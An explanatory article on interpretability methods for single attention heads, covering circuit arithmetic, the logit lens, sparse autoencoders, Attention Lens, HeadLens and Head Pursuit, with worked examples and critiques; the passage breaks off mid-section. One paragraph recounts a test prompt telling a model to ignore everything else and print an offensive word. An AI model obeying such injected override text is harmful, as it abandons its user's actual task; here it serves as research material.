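# Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and learned lenses for single attention heads

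## What an attention head writes, and what a sparse autoencoder does

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It carries information from earlier words in a text to the position the model is processing. That information travels as a vector, a list of unlabeled numbers, so a researcher can see which earlier words a head drew on without knowing what it took from them. Two families of methods try to identify that information in a trained model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite the vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for something a person can name. Learned lenses, such as Attention Lens, turn the output of one head into scores over the words in the model's vocabulary. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does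 by the computation inside it, and both rely on a short piece of arithmetic.

### One head, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Transformers alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, so information can move from one token to another only through an attention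 head.

Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream vector x by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value vector v. These vectors are short, often 64 numbers each. To update one position (the destination), the head takes the dot product of the destination's query with the key at each position up to and including the destination (the sources). It divides each dot product by the square root of the head's dimension to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For instance, scores of 1.1 and 0 become attention weights of about 0.75 and 0.25.

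The head then mixes the value vectors using those weights:

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here a₁ is the attention weight on the first source token, v₁ is that token's value vector, and z is the head's output before projection. The vector z is in the head's own space, which has fewer dimensions than the residual stream. The layer multiplies z by the head's own slice of the output matrix W_O, which gives a vector with as many dimensions as the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream.

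Textbook descriptions put the last step differently. They join the z vectors of all the heads end to end, into the concatenated z, and multiply once by the whole of W_O. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are the same calculation, because a matrix times a stacked vector is the sum of its slices times the pieces. So the attention output, meaning everything the layer adds to the stream at one position, is a sum over heads. Each z is itself a sum over source tokens, which splits the total again into one term for every pair of head and source token:

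attention output = sum over heads h and source tokens j of (aₕⱼ × W_Oₕ vₕⱼ)

Take a layer with two heads of dimension 2, a residual stream of length 4 and two source tokens, A and B. Head 1 has value vectors (2, 0) for A and (0, 4) for B, with attention weights 0.75 and 0.25, so its z is (1.5, 1). Head 2 has values (1, 1) and (3, −1) with weights of 0.5 each, so its z is (2, 0). The concatenated z is (1.5, 1, 2, 0). Suppose head 1's slice of W_O sends a pair (p, q) to (p, q, 0, p), and head 2's slice sends it to (0, p, q, p). The four terms and their totals are then:

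| | From token A | From token B | Both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (1.5, 0, 0, 1.5) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1, 0, 1.5) |
| Head 2 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1.5, −0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2, 0, 2) |
| Both heads | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2) | (0, 2.5, −0.5, 1.5) | **(1.5, 3, 0, 3.5)** |

The bottom right cell is the vector the layer adds to the stream. Any dot product with this vector splits in the same way. A detector with weights (0, 1, 0, 1) gives 6.5 on the total: 1.5 from A through head 1, 1 from B through head 1, 1 from A through head 2 and 3 from B through head 2. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to trace a dictionary entry back to the heads and tokens that activated it.

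The split over source tokens holds only while the attention weights are fixed. Changing token B also changes its key, which alters the softmax and therefore the weight on A. Elhage and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment in which they record every head's attention weights in one run, then run the model again with those weights frozen. In a transformer made only of attention layers, the final scores then become a linear function of the input tokens. (They set aside layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it; real analyses have to freeze that as well.) Freezing the weights does not explain why the head attended to A three times as much as to B.

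### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Different matrices determine where a head attends and what it writes. The attention score between a destination and a source depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. What the head writes from an attended token depends on W_V and its slice of W_O only through their product, the OV circuit. If two destinations attend to the same source token with equal weight, the head writes the same vector from that token to both.

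That separation causes visible errors. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit lets both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit lets "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot represent the combination of all three words.

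A head's W_V and W_O affect the model's behaviour only through their product, so one could rotate the coordinates of the head's z and undo the rotation in W_O without changing that behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of z to be meaningful.

Induction, in which a head completes a repeated sequence, comes up often in this literature. Suppose a text contains "blackboard" and later "black" again. At the second "black", the head attends to the "board" that followed the first "black" and raises the score of "board" as the next token. It can find that "board" because a head in an earlier layer has written into each position which token came before it, so the query at the second "black" matches the key at "board".

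### Reading a vector as words

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of the residual stream with each row is that token's logit, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities for the next token. If the row for "board" in the toy example were (0, 1, 0, 1), the attention output above would add 6.5 to the logit of "board", provided nothing later in the network changed its contribution.

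A researcher can also apply W_U to stream vectors from before the final layer. The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and named the method the logit lens. In the version with 1.5 billion parameters, each stream vector has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Applying W_U to vectors from the middle of the network gave guesses that were often wrong but usually plausible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the intermediate guess was "oreceptor", and in later layers it changed to "oregressive".

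It is a little surprising that the logit lens works. A network could rotate its stream at every layer and still compute the same function, but the lens would then show gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, the lens works because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep one coordinate system in use throughout. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and points to representational drift, in which the same feature takes different forms at different layers.

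Even on GPT-2, the lens misses some information. The model correctly repeated the rare word "plasma" in a sentence that required it, but the word appeared in the lens only in the very last layers. The information needed to copy it must have been available earlier in some form that does not look like a prediction of "plasma". A head's output has the same length as the residual stream, so W_U can be applied to it too, and Elhage and colleagues do this to measure how much an induction head raises the correct token's logit. But a head in the middle of a network may write something that matters only to a later layer, in which case the words nearest to its output may be irrelevant.

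### Features and superposition

The alternative is to look for units inside the vector without assuming that they correspond to words. In this literature, a feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept or function. The length along that direction gives the feature's strength. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. They also note that the strongest form of the assumption, that models represent every concept linearly, is false for some models.

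An OV circuit maps the features a head reads to the features it writes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes, describes a copying head as one that reads the feature "this token is X" and writes the feature "say X". A head that attends to the previous token reads the same feature and writes "the previous token was X".

The units that the architecture supplies, such as neurons and attention heads, are mostly unsatisfactory for analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sharkey and colleagues judge that attention heads are no better than neurons. A single piece of attention computation may also be spread across several heads, a hypothesis called attention superposition. *Language Model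 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends neurons as units, but its defence does not carry over easily to z, because z's coordinates can be rotated without changing the model's output if the weights are adjusted to match.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colour. Red is the arrow (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so three colours share two dimensions, with their arrows 120 degrees apart. Mixing colours means adding arrows, and different mixtures can land on the same point. One third of red gives (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue.

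Sparsity removes the ambiguity. If at most two of the three colours are present at once, (1/3, 0) can only be dark red. But the scheme can then no longer store salmon or white, which contain all three.

We recover the ingredients by taking a dot product with each arrow. Pure red gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0, 0. Red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1/2, 1/2, 0, so the colours are right but at half their strength. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove general versions of this. With d dimensions, n features and well-spread directions, the method finds which features are active in almost all cases, as long as their expected number is at most of order d/log n. A guarantee for every possible combination is harder, and for the most evenly spread sets of directions it holds only up to about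 √d active features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) had shown that small networks can learn such packings in training when their input features are sparse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the experiment with 32 features of declining importance, each absent 95% of the time, and a bottleneck of 8 dimensions. The network represented the 22 most important features well and did not represent the other 10 at all.

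### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the packing without anyone telling it what the features are. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on a large sample of activations from a model whose own weights no longer change. Write x for the activation, which could be an MLP's neurons, the residual stream or the concatenated z. In the form Bricken and colleagues use, the encoder computes

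f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a unit vector, the dictionary entry for feature i. The number fᵢ measures how active that feature is, and the two b vectors are learned offsets. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, trained on 8 billion activations. The reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture.

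Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of the activations fᵢ, so most of them end up at zero. A larger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse.

The penalty has a side effect. Suppose x is exactly a times one dictionary direction. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the SAE under-reports a feature it has identified perfectly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty and building sparsity into the encoder:

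f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise ‖x − x̂‖². Bal compared L1 and TopK on the toy network by fixing which features were active and then refitting their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5% in the L1 version and barely changed with TopK. Both designs can leave dead features, which are entries that never activate over a large sample of text.

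Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer encoder partly because it is a weak way to solve the recovery problem. A more powerful algorithm might extract features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model itself cannot access. A one-layer encoder makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the training loss does not measure what later layers do with x.

### Reproducing an activation and finding what the model uses

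Reconstruction fidelity is how closely the decomposition reproduces the activation. Researchers measure it by comparing x̂ with x, and by replacing x with x̂ and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Loss recovered scores the second test, while L0, the average number of features active on a token, measures sparsity. The features can't account for the layer unless they reconstruct it well, but good reconstruction isn't enough. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active entry per input would reconstruct everything perfectly by memorising the data, and would explain nothing.

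Ordinary dictionaries can fail in a less severe way, by explaining most of the variance while missing most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all among the most frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

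A decomposition is causally relevant if the model uses the features it identifies. This can be tested by changing a feature's activation and checking whether the model's behaviour shifts as the interpretation predicts. Bal ran such tests on the 22 features of the toy network, each of which had a close geometric match in the SAE's dictionary. A match was causally inert if the dictionary entry never fired when its feature was present. This was true of 2 of the 22 matches in a well-trained SAE and 17 in a badly trained one.

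Some of these failures arise because superposition can place two features in opposite directions along one line. The usual similarity score ignores sign, so one dictionary entry counts as a match for both features, although its encoder fires for only one. Deleting the entry then has no effect on the other feature, but pushing the activation along the entry's direction still steers that feature. In a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, Bal tried 83 concepts, found matches for 7 and judged one of those inert. These are too few cases to estimate a rate.

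A failed search is ambiguous too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a missing feature may reflect the wrong layer, dictionary size, penalty or dataset, and need not mean that the model lacks the variable. Interventions also need a control. Korznikov and colleagues used activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to compare fully trained SAEs with versions in which they kept the dictionary directions or activation patterns at or near random values. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

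## Attention Lens and other ways to read one head's output as words

A lens turns a head's output into a ranked list of words, without a search for features or any labeling afterwards. The logit lens uses W_U to produce this list, but W_U may translate the output of a head in the middle of the network badly. *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by training a separate translation for every head.

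### Attention Lens

Their model was GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For each head, the lens is a trainable matrix L that takes the head's output a, a vector of 768 numbers, and returns one score per token. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts L to bring the decoded scores close to O, the scores the model gives at the end of its run:

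L* = arg min over L of D_KL(L(a) ‖ O)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is defined on probabilities, so both sets of scores presumably go through a softmax first. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over tokens of P × log(P/Q), and swapping P and Q changes the result.

Suppose the model gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each and "fish" one chance in a million. One lens puts all its probability on "cat", and another gives "cat" and "dog" 45% each and "fish" 10%. In the printed order, with the lens first, the first lens scores 0.69 and the second scores 1.06, where lower is better. In the reverse order, the second lens scores about 0.11 and the first lens's score is infinite. The printed order therefore rewards a lens for avoiding words that the model gives almost no probability, while the reverse order rewards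 it for covering every word that the model gives a high probability.

The order also matters when a head's output does not determine the model's prediction. Suppose a head writes the same vector in two equally common contexts. The model gives "cat" 90%, "dog" 1% and "the" 9% in one context, and swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" in the other. The lens's best single answer under the reverse order is the ordinary average, which gives "the" 9%. The printed order instead favours the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, which gives about 34% each to "cat" and "dog" and 32% to "the". The share of "the" rises because it has 9% in both contexts, while "cat" and "dog" each drop to 1% in one. If Sakarvadia and colleagues trained with the objective as printed, their lenses lean towards common words whenever a head's output carries little information about the prediction.

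Training took about 1,200 GPU hours for the 12 lenses of each layer, or over 14,000 for the whole model. Each lens was trained for about 250,000 steps on text from books. A lens has about 38 million parameters, so the 144 lenses have about 5.5 billion, roughly 34 times as many as the model. Most of these parameters have no effect on the readings. A head in GPT-2 Small computes its output from a z of only 64 numbers, so the output always lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space, and the lens's effect on the remaining dimensions is never used.

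The paper's main examples come from head 8 in layer 9. GPT-2 Small completes "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the" with "Ku Klux Klan". For this prompt, the lens's top 50 tokens include "Negro", "Confederacy", "Railroad" and "Confederate", and Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest investigating the head as a source of racial bias. When they ask the model to correct the grammar of "The apple are red", the lens returns almost only punctuation and very common words, such as "and", "a", "in" and "of". After they add an instruction to ignore everything else and print the word "Nazi", the list includes "German", "Holocaust", "Reich" and "Hitler", along with many of the same common words.

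I would not put much weight on these lists. A comparison prompt would have helped, because the second prompt contains the word "Nazi" and an innocent sentence about German history might produce a similar list. That would mean the lens had detected the topic rather than an attack.

 The common words that turn up for both prompts may say more about the lens's training than about the head.

Sakarvadia and colleagues judged whether the lenses improve on W_U only by comparing the two sets of words for the same head. They found the lens's words richer but gave no score for the comparison. They planned to test the lenses later with causal basis extraction, which looks for the directions in an activation that most affect a lens's output and checks whether they also affect the model's output. They also had doubts about the training target. If heads retrieve information, they argued, a lens should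 perhaps relate a head's output to the model's input rather than to its prediction, as theirs does.

The causal test has not been done yet. Sakarvadia's (2024) master's thesis, *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, reprints the paper as a chapter and still lists the test as future work. Sakarvadia explains that a trained decoder may pick up a mere correlation, so researchers should use its readings to guide an edit and check that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Elsewhere in the thesis, Sakarvadia does make edits of this kind, adding missing information (such as "The Great Barrier Reef") to an attention layer's output on questions that need two steps of recall. This raises the probability of the right answer by up to 424%. But the main experiment translates the added words with the unembedding matrix rather than a lens, so its success doesn't validate the lenses.

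Two later papers consider Attention Lens, but neither provides the test. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) chose not to train a lens for each head because the resources required grow too quickly for models with billions of parameters. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a modified version on another model and compared it with their own method.

### What a head contributes and what its output predicts

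If the logit lens shows token X for a head's output a, the head writes X in a direct sense. Leaving normalisation aside, W_U a is exactly what the head adds to the final logits through the residual stream, bypassing all later layers. A trained lens instead estimates what the model is likely to predict in the end, given the head's output. Its matrix L can exploit any link in the training text between that output and the final prediction, whether or not the model uses the link, so the lens can show X even when the head does not write X.

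If a head writes the same vector at every position of every text, its output carries no information about the text. The best its lens can do is return an average of the model's predictions, which will consist of common tokens such as commas, "the" and "and". The head might actually be raising the logit of a different word by a fixed amount. The readings for head 8 in layer 9 do change with the prompt, but the list for the grammar prompt looks a lot like such an average. Because the lens is linear, one could subtract its average reading over many texts and look at what remains.

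A harder case is a head whose output is used by a later head. In the induction example, an early head marks "board" as the token that follows "black", and a later head relies on this mark. Suppose W_U maps the mark to zero, so that it has no direct effect on any logit. A trained lens would still produce a sensible list, because knowing that "black" came one place earlier helps to predict the next word. For example, "white" often comes two places after "black", as in "black and white". The lens would learn to show "white", and a reader would conclude that the head promotes "white". But the head actually helps the model predict "board" later in the text, and "board" may not be on the list.

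A learned lens can even get the sign of a head's effect wrong. For example, a head might lower the score of a word whenever the model is about to repeat it. If the word often remains fairly likely afterward, the head's output is good evidence that the word is coming, and a lens trained on final predictions will rank it near the top.

Training a lens towards the model's final prediction can also hide information present in the vector it reads. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), which studies whole residual stream vectors instead of single heads, leaves the Tuned Lens out of its comparisons for this reason. The Tuned Lens learns one translation per layer with the same kind of target, so it may favour words linked to the eventual answer over concepts the model uses on the way. *iLens* cites a 2026 result by Gurnee and colleagues in which the Tuned Lens was worse than the untrained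 logit lens at recovering such intermediate concepts. Nobody has run that comparison on the lenses of Attention Lens, but they have the same target, and one head's output usually contains less information about the answer than the whole stream does.

A trained lens can show words that the head doesn't promote and miss information that the head carries. Testing whether a head contributes X requires changing the head's output and measuring the effect on X.

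### HeadLens and the shared translator

Che and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts the objects in a picture. This vision-language model converts patches of an image into tokens and processes them together with text. It has 28 layers of 28 heads, 784 in all. To find the heads that matter for counting, the researchers made pairs of images with different numbers of dots, ran the model on one image, and replaced a single head's output with its output on the other. For 43 heads (5.5%), this changed the answer's logit by more than their threshold.

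To find out what those heads write, they built a tool called HeadLens. It starts from the concatenated z of a layer, replaces every head's part with zeros except for the one of interest, and multiplies by W_O. This gives the vector which that head alone adds to the residual stream. A translator then maps the vector into the form that the last layer would produce, and the model's own final normalisation and W_U turn the result into word scores. The translator has the form

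T(x) = Ax + b

where A is a matrix of 3,584 × 3,584 numbers and b is a constant vector. There is only one translator per layer, and Che and colleagues train it on the full attention output, never on a single head.

The HeadLens paper criticizes Attention Lens for training every head's lens to imitate the model's final answer. It argues that most heads have nothing to do with counting, and that many of those that do handle intermediate steps. If each head gets its own flexible translation, nearly all of them will appear to encode the answer. According to the paper, such a lens detects that information exists in a head, while HeadLens measures what the head causally contributes.

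Their appendix tests part of this on 2,000 images of one to ten coloured polygons. Averaged over all heads, the top word from the per-head lenses matched the model's final answer 40.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for HeadLens. Always guessing the same number would be right about 10% of the time, since the ten counts are equally common. The KL divergence from the final answer was below 3 for nearly all of the per-head lenses, but ranged from 0 to 30 for HeadLens. So per-head training does make most heads look alike.

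The comparison has some weaknesses. Che and colleagues use a version of AttentionLens that differs from the original design. Theirs maps a head's z, which has 128 numbers, to a vector of 3,584 and then applies the model's own W_U, whereas the original learns its scores for all 50,000 tokens freely. That extra freedom could well make the problem worse in the original, but these figures don't measure it. To show that HeadLens separates heads more clearly, they also divide the best head's score by the average, and get 5.8 for HeadLens and 2.8 for the alternative. That score counts the colour and shape words among a head's top ten, which is an odd way to find the heads that matter.

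It is also doubtful that the shared translator avoids this criticism. It is trained to match the same final answer, with the KL divergence in the same order. Sharing doesn't make it less flexible either. Its matrix has 3,584 × 3,584 parameters, exactly as many as 28 separate maps from 128 numbers to 3,584. If W_O is invertible, as a square matrix of trained weights usually is, the heads write into separate parts of the residual stream. A single matrix A can then treat each part differently, so one shared translator could reproduce any set of per-head translations.

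Per-head training and training on the full attention output use different training signals. The first resembles a series of regressions with one predictor each, and the second resembles one regression with all the predictors together. Suppose that head 1 writes the correct count and head 2 writes the count plus some random error. Training separately gives each head a translation that returns a good guess, but when the translations are trained together, the best solution uses only head 1. If both heads write the exact count, the training data can't determine how to divide the credit between them, so the split depends on where training started.

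This means that no head has to match the answer by itself, which probably explains the sparser picture. But a head's weight still depends on how well its output helps to predict the answer, given the other heads. Training doesn't take into account what the later layers do with that output, so a head whose output is used only by another head could still be decoded as a number word. If a head writes nothing, its reading is whatever the constant b decodes to, so the problem of the uninformative head remains. The final normalisation also rescales the vector before decoding, so a weak output can look as definite as a strong one.

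The best evidence for the readings comes from the separate swapping experiment, in which heads 24, 25 and 26 in layer 26 have the largest effect on the answer. HeadLens gives the correct count as the top word for these heads 53%, 77% and 55% of the time, and the per-head lenses pick out the same three heads.

This agreement does not hold further down the ranking. Of the 20 most important heads, ten have the correct count as their top word no more than 5% of the time. The fourth most important, head 10 in layer 18, has it 3% of the time, and the fifth, head 1 in layer 16, never does. Both direct over 90% of their attention to the image. Che and colleagues suggest that such heads pass on visual information without encoding a number directly, which would make them real examples of heads that write for later layers. Anyone who used the readings to decide which heads matter for counting would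 miss them.

Some of the interpretations go further than the evidence. Che and colleagues call head 19 in layer 23 a difficulty-aware head because its top words include "no" and "unnecessary" when the image has one dot, and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" when it has many. The swapping experiment shows that this head affects the count, but it doesn't test whether the head represents difficulty. Testing that would require changing the part of its output that produces the difficulty words and checking, for instance, whether the model becomes more hesitant.

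HeadLens is much faster to train. Training its 28 translators on the polygon images took 38 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for 784 separate lenses.

### Decoding with the model's own weights

A decoder that uses only the model's own weights can't learn accidental links from a training text. If W_U gives a word a high score, the head's output directly pushes the model's prediction towards that word. But the decoder can't translate the output into words when the head writes in a form that W_U doesn't decode.

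Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, show how often this happens among heads known to be influential. They asked vision-language models to name the main object in a photograph. For each photograph, they cut off a random 75% of the heads from the image's content, recorded the logit of the right answer, and repeated this 10,000 times. They used linear regression to estimate how much each head contributed, then applied the logit lens to the five most influential heads for each image.

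Most of the printed examples are readable. For a photograph of a dog, the most influential head in LLaVA-1.5-7B gives "dog", "fetch", "water" and "beach". For a boat, the most influential head gives "boat", "floating" and "dock". But the second most influential head for the dog, head 26 in layer 14, gives mainly fragments such as "oga", "heits" and "ixel", along with "owner" and "portrait". For a doughnut, none of the five lists contains the word itself, though several contain "cookie" or "bread", and one head again gives mostly fragments. Three images are too few to estimate what share of influential heads is unreadable, but they show that a head can be influential even when its list is meaningless.

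Another limitation of the logit lens is that it tends to list the same thing several times. Suppose a head writes (3, 0, 2), and the rows of W_U are (1, 0, 0) for "red", (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "crimson" and (0, 0, 1) for "dog". The logits are 3, 2.4 and 2, so the top two words are "red" and "crimson", even though the vector is three times the "red" row plus two times the "dog" row.

Basile and colleagues avoid this problem with matching pursuit, an older technique from signal processing. It picks the word that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the word that best fits the remainder. In the example, subtracting "red" leaves (0, 0, 2), so "crimson" now scores zero and "dog" is correctly picked second. The logit lens is equivalent to the first step of this procedure on a single example. Their version, Head Pursuit, takes many steps, works on a head's outputs for a whole dataset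 at once, and recalculates the strengths of all the chosen words after each step. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its dictionary consists of the rows of W_U and needs no training.

The Head Pursuit paper tested the method on Mistral-7B with trivia questions. For head 14 in layer 25, Head Pursuit returned "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". The logit lens, combined over the same data, returned "Sunday", "breakfast", "Oct", "October" and "February". For another head, Head Pursuit returned five nationalities, while four of the logit lens's five entries were forms of "America" or "American".

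A tidier word list may not be more accurate, so Basile and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the heads' outputs. They restricted the dictionary to words for one topic, ranked the heads by how much of their variation those words could explain, and reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. As controls, they did the same with heads chosen by the logit lens and with random heads, mostly from the same layers. The table gives results for 16 heads. A value of 1 means no change from the normal model, and lower values mean a stronger effect.

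| Measure after reversing 16 heads | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on handwritten digits | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on textures | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Colour words in image captions | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Sentiment words in image captions | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| Quantity words in image captions | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Toxic replies, web prompts | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
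| Toxic replies, engineered prompts | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The effect on captions is striking because their quality otherwise stayed high, with scores between 83% and 98% of normal. The researchers saw little effect on textures until they reversed 32 heads. In the trivia experiment, reversing eight heads chosen for country names hurt performance more on questions whose answer was a country than on other questions. Reversing heads chosen by the logit lens hurt performance equally on both.

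This is much better evidence than a list of words, though it applies to groups of heads and whole topics. Reversing a head's output is a drastic change, equivalent to subtracting it twice. It also affects everything that later layers compute from that output, so the result can't establish that the heads act by promoting the listed words directly. The fitting step also ignores signs, so a head that consistently suppresses colour words would fit the colour dictionary as well as one that promotes them.

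The choice of words also affects which heads the method selects. With Gemma3-12B, Basile and colleagues had to remove sentiment words that the model splits into several tokens, because otherwise the method selected heads that specialise in writing single letters.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, go beyond describing heads with the logit lens and use it to build a new lens. They put random English words on top of photographs and asked four vision-language models to transcribe them, which is optical character recognition (OCR). They applied the logit lens to each head's output and scored the head by the average probability given to the correct word. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages, the models could no longer do the task. Doing the same to random heads from the late layers did less damage. This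 suggests that the heads with the most readable outputs, at least as a group, also played a causal role in the task.

The heads turned out to do more than read text. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". This suggested using the heads' weights to translate any image token. They added up the OV circuits of the selected heads into one matrix and applied the logit lens to the result:

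M = sum over selected heads of W_O W_V

reading of x = logit lens(Mx)

The reading shows which words all these heads would promote together if they attended fully to the vector x, rather than what one head wrote on a given occasion. It also applies heads from late layers to vectors from early ones, which can't happen in the model.

The lens nonetheless gives sensible words for image tokens from the first layer, where the plain logit lens gives mostly noise. The gain was modest on a test of locating objects in photographs, where the average overlap with the correct region in Qwen3-VL-8B was 0.190, compared with 0.161 for the logit lens and 0.167 for a lens built from random heads. The lens was better at detecting whether an object was present, and on that task the lens built from selected heads also did better than one built from every head in the model.

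Feucht and colleagues then used the lens in reverse to edit the image tokens. Using an approximate inverse of M, they computed a direction for "tractor" and one for "revolver", removed the first from the tokens and added the second. The model then described a surreal revolver modified to look like a classic car, with the wheels and licence plate from the original photograph. Over 256 images, such edits worked better than edits made directly with rows of W_U. The new concept generally had to be added more strongly than the old one had been present, by a factor of four or five in the printed examples.

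## Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs: the method and how features are traced to heads

Kissane and colleagues train an SAE on the outputs of a whole attention layer. The SAE learns its own dictionary instead of starting from the model's vocabulary, as the lenses above do. They then use the attention calculation to work out which heads and earlier tokens activated each entry.

They began with the second attention layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer language model built for interpretability research. That layer has eight heads of 64 numbers each, so its concatenated z has 512. The dictionary has 16,384 entries. They then trained SAEs on all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, one per layer, and on a single layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 24,576 entries, or 49,152 in layers 5 and 7. Each SAE took one night to train on one GPU, a small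 fraction of what Attention Lens needed for a layer.

### One dictionary for the whole layer

Kissane and colleagues decided against training a separate dictionary for each head, although this would have made it obvious which head a feature belongs to. The model may represent a feature as a combination of several heads' outputs. Separate dictionaries could find only each head's part of such a feature, and nothing in their training would link the parts.

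A joint dictionary has the opposite bias. The L1 penalty favors merging the outputs of heads that write on the same tokens, even if the heads do unrelated jobs that happen to coincide. Suppose head 1 writes a vector of length 0.6 and head 2 writes one of length 0.8, always on the same tokens. A single joint entry covers both with an activation of 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Two separate entries would need activations of 0.6 and 0.8, which makes the L1 penalty 1.4 times as high.

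Google's researchers also trained a joint SAE on the concatenated z of each layer, but for much larger models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wanted to describe individual heads, so in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* they trained a separate SAE for each head of GPT-2 Small.

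The SAE of Kissane and colleagues decomposes the concatenated z as

z_cat = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b + ε

This is the decoder's formula from earlier plus the reconstruction error ε, which makes the equation exact. A researcher can therefore put the right-hand side into a running model and change only one fᵢ. Because W_O is a linear map, feature i adds fᵢ × W_O dᵢ to the residual stream. Multiplying W_O dᵢ by W_U gives the feature's approximate direct effect on the logit of every word.

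### Dividing a feature among the heads

The concatenated z keeps each head's numbers in a separate block, so a feature's direction splits into blocks too. Write dᵢₖ for the slice of dᵢ that belongs to head k. The method's weight-based head attribution is the length of that slice as a share of the summed lengths:

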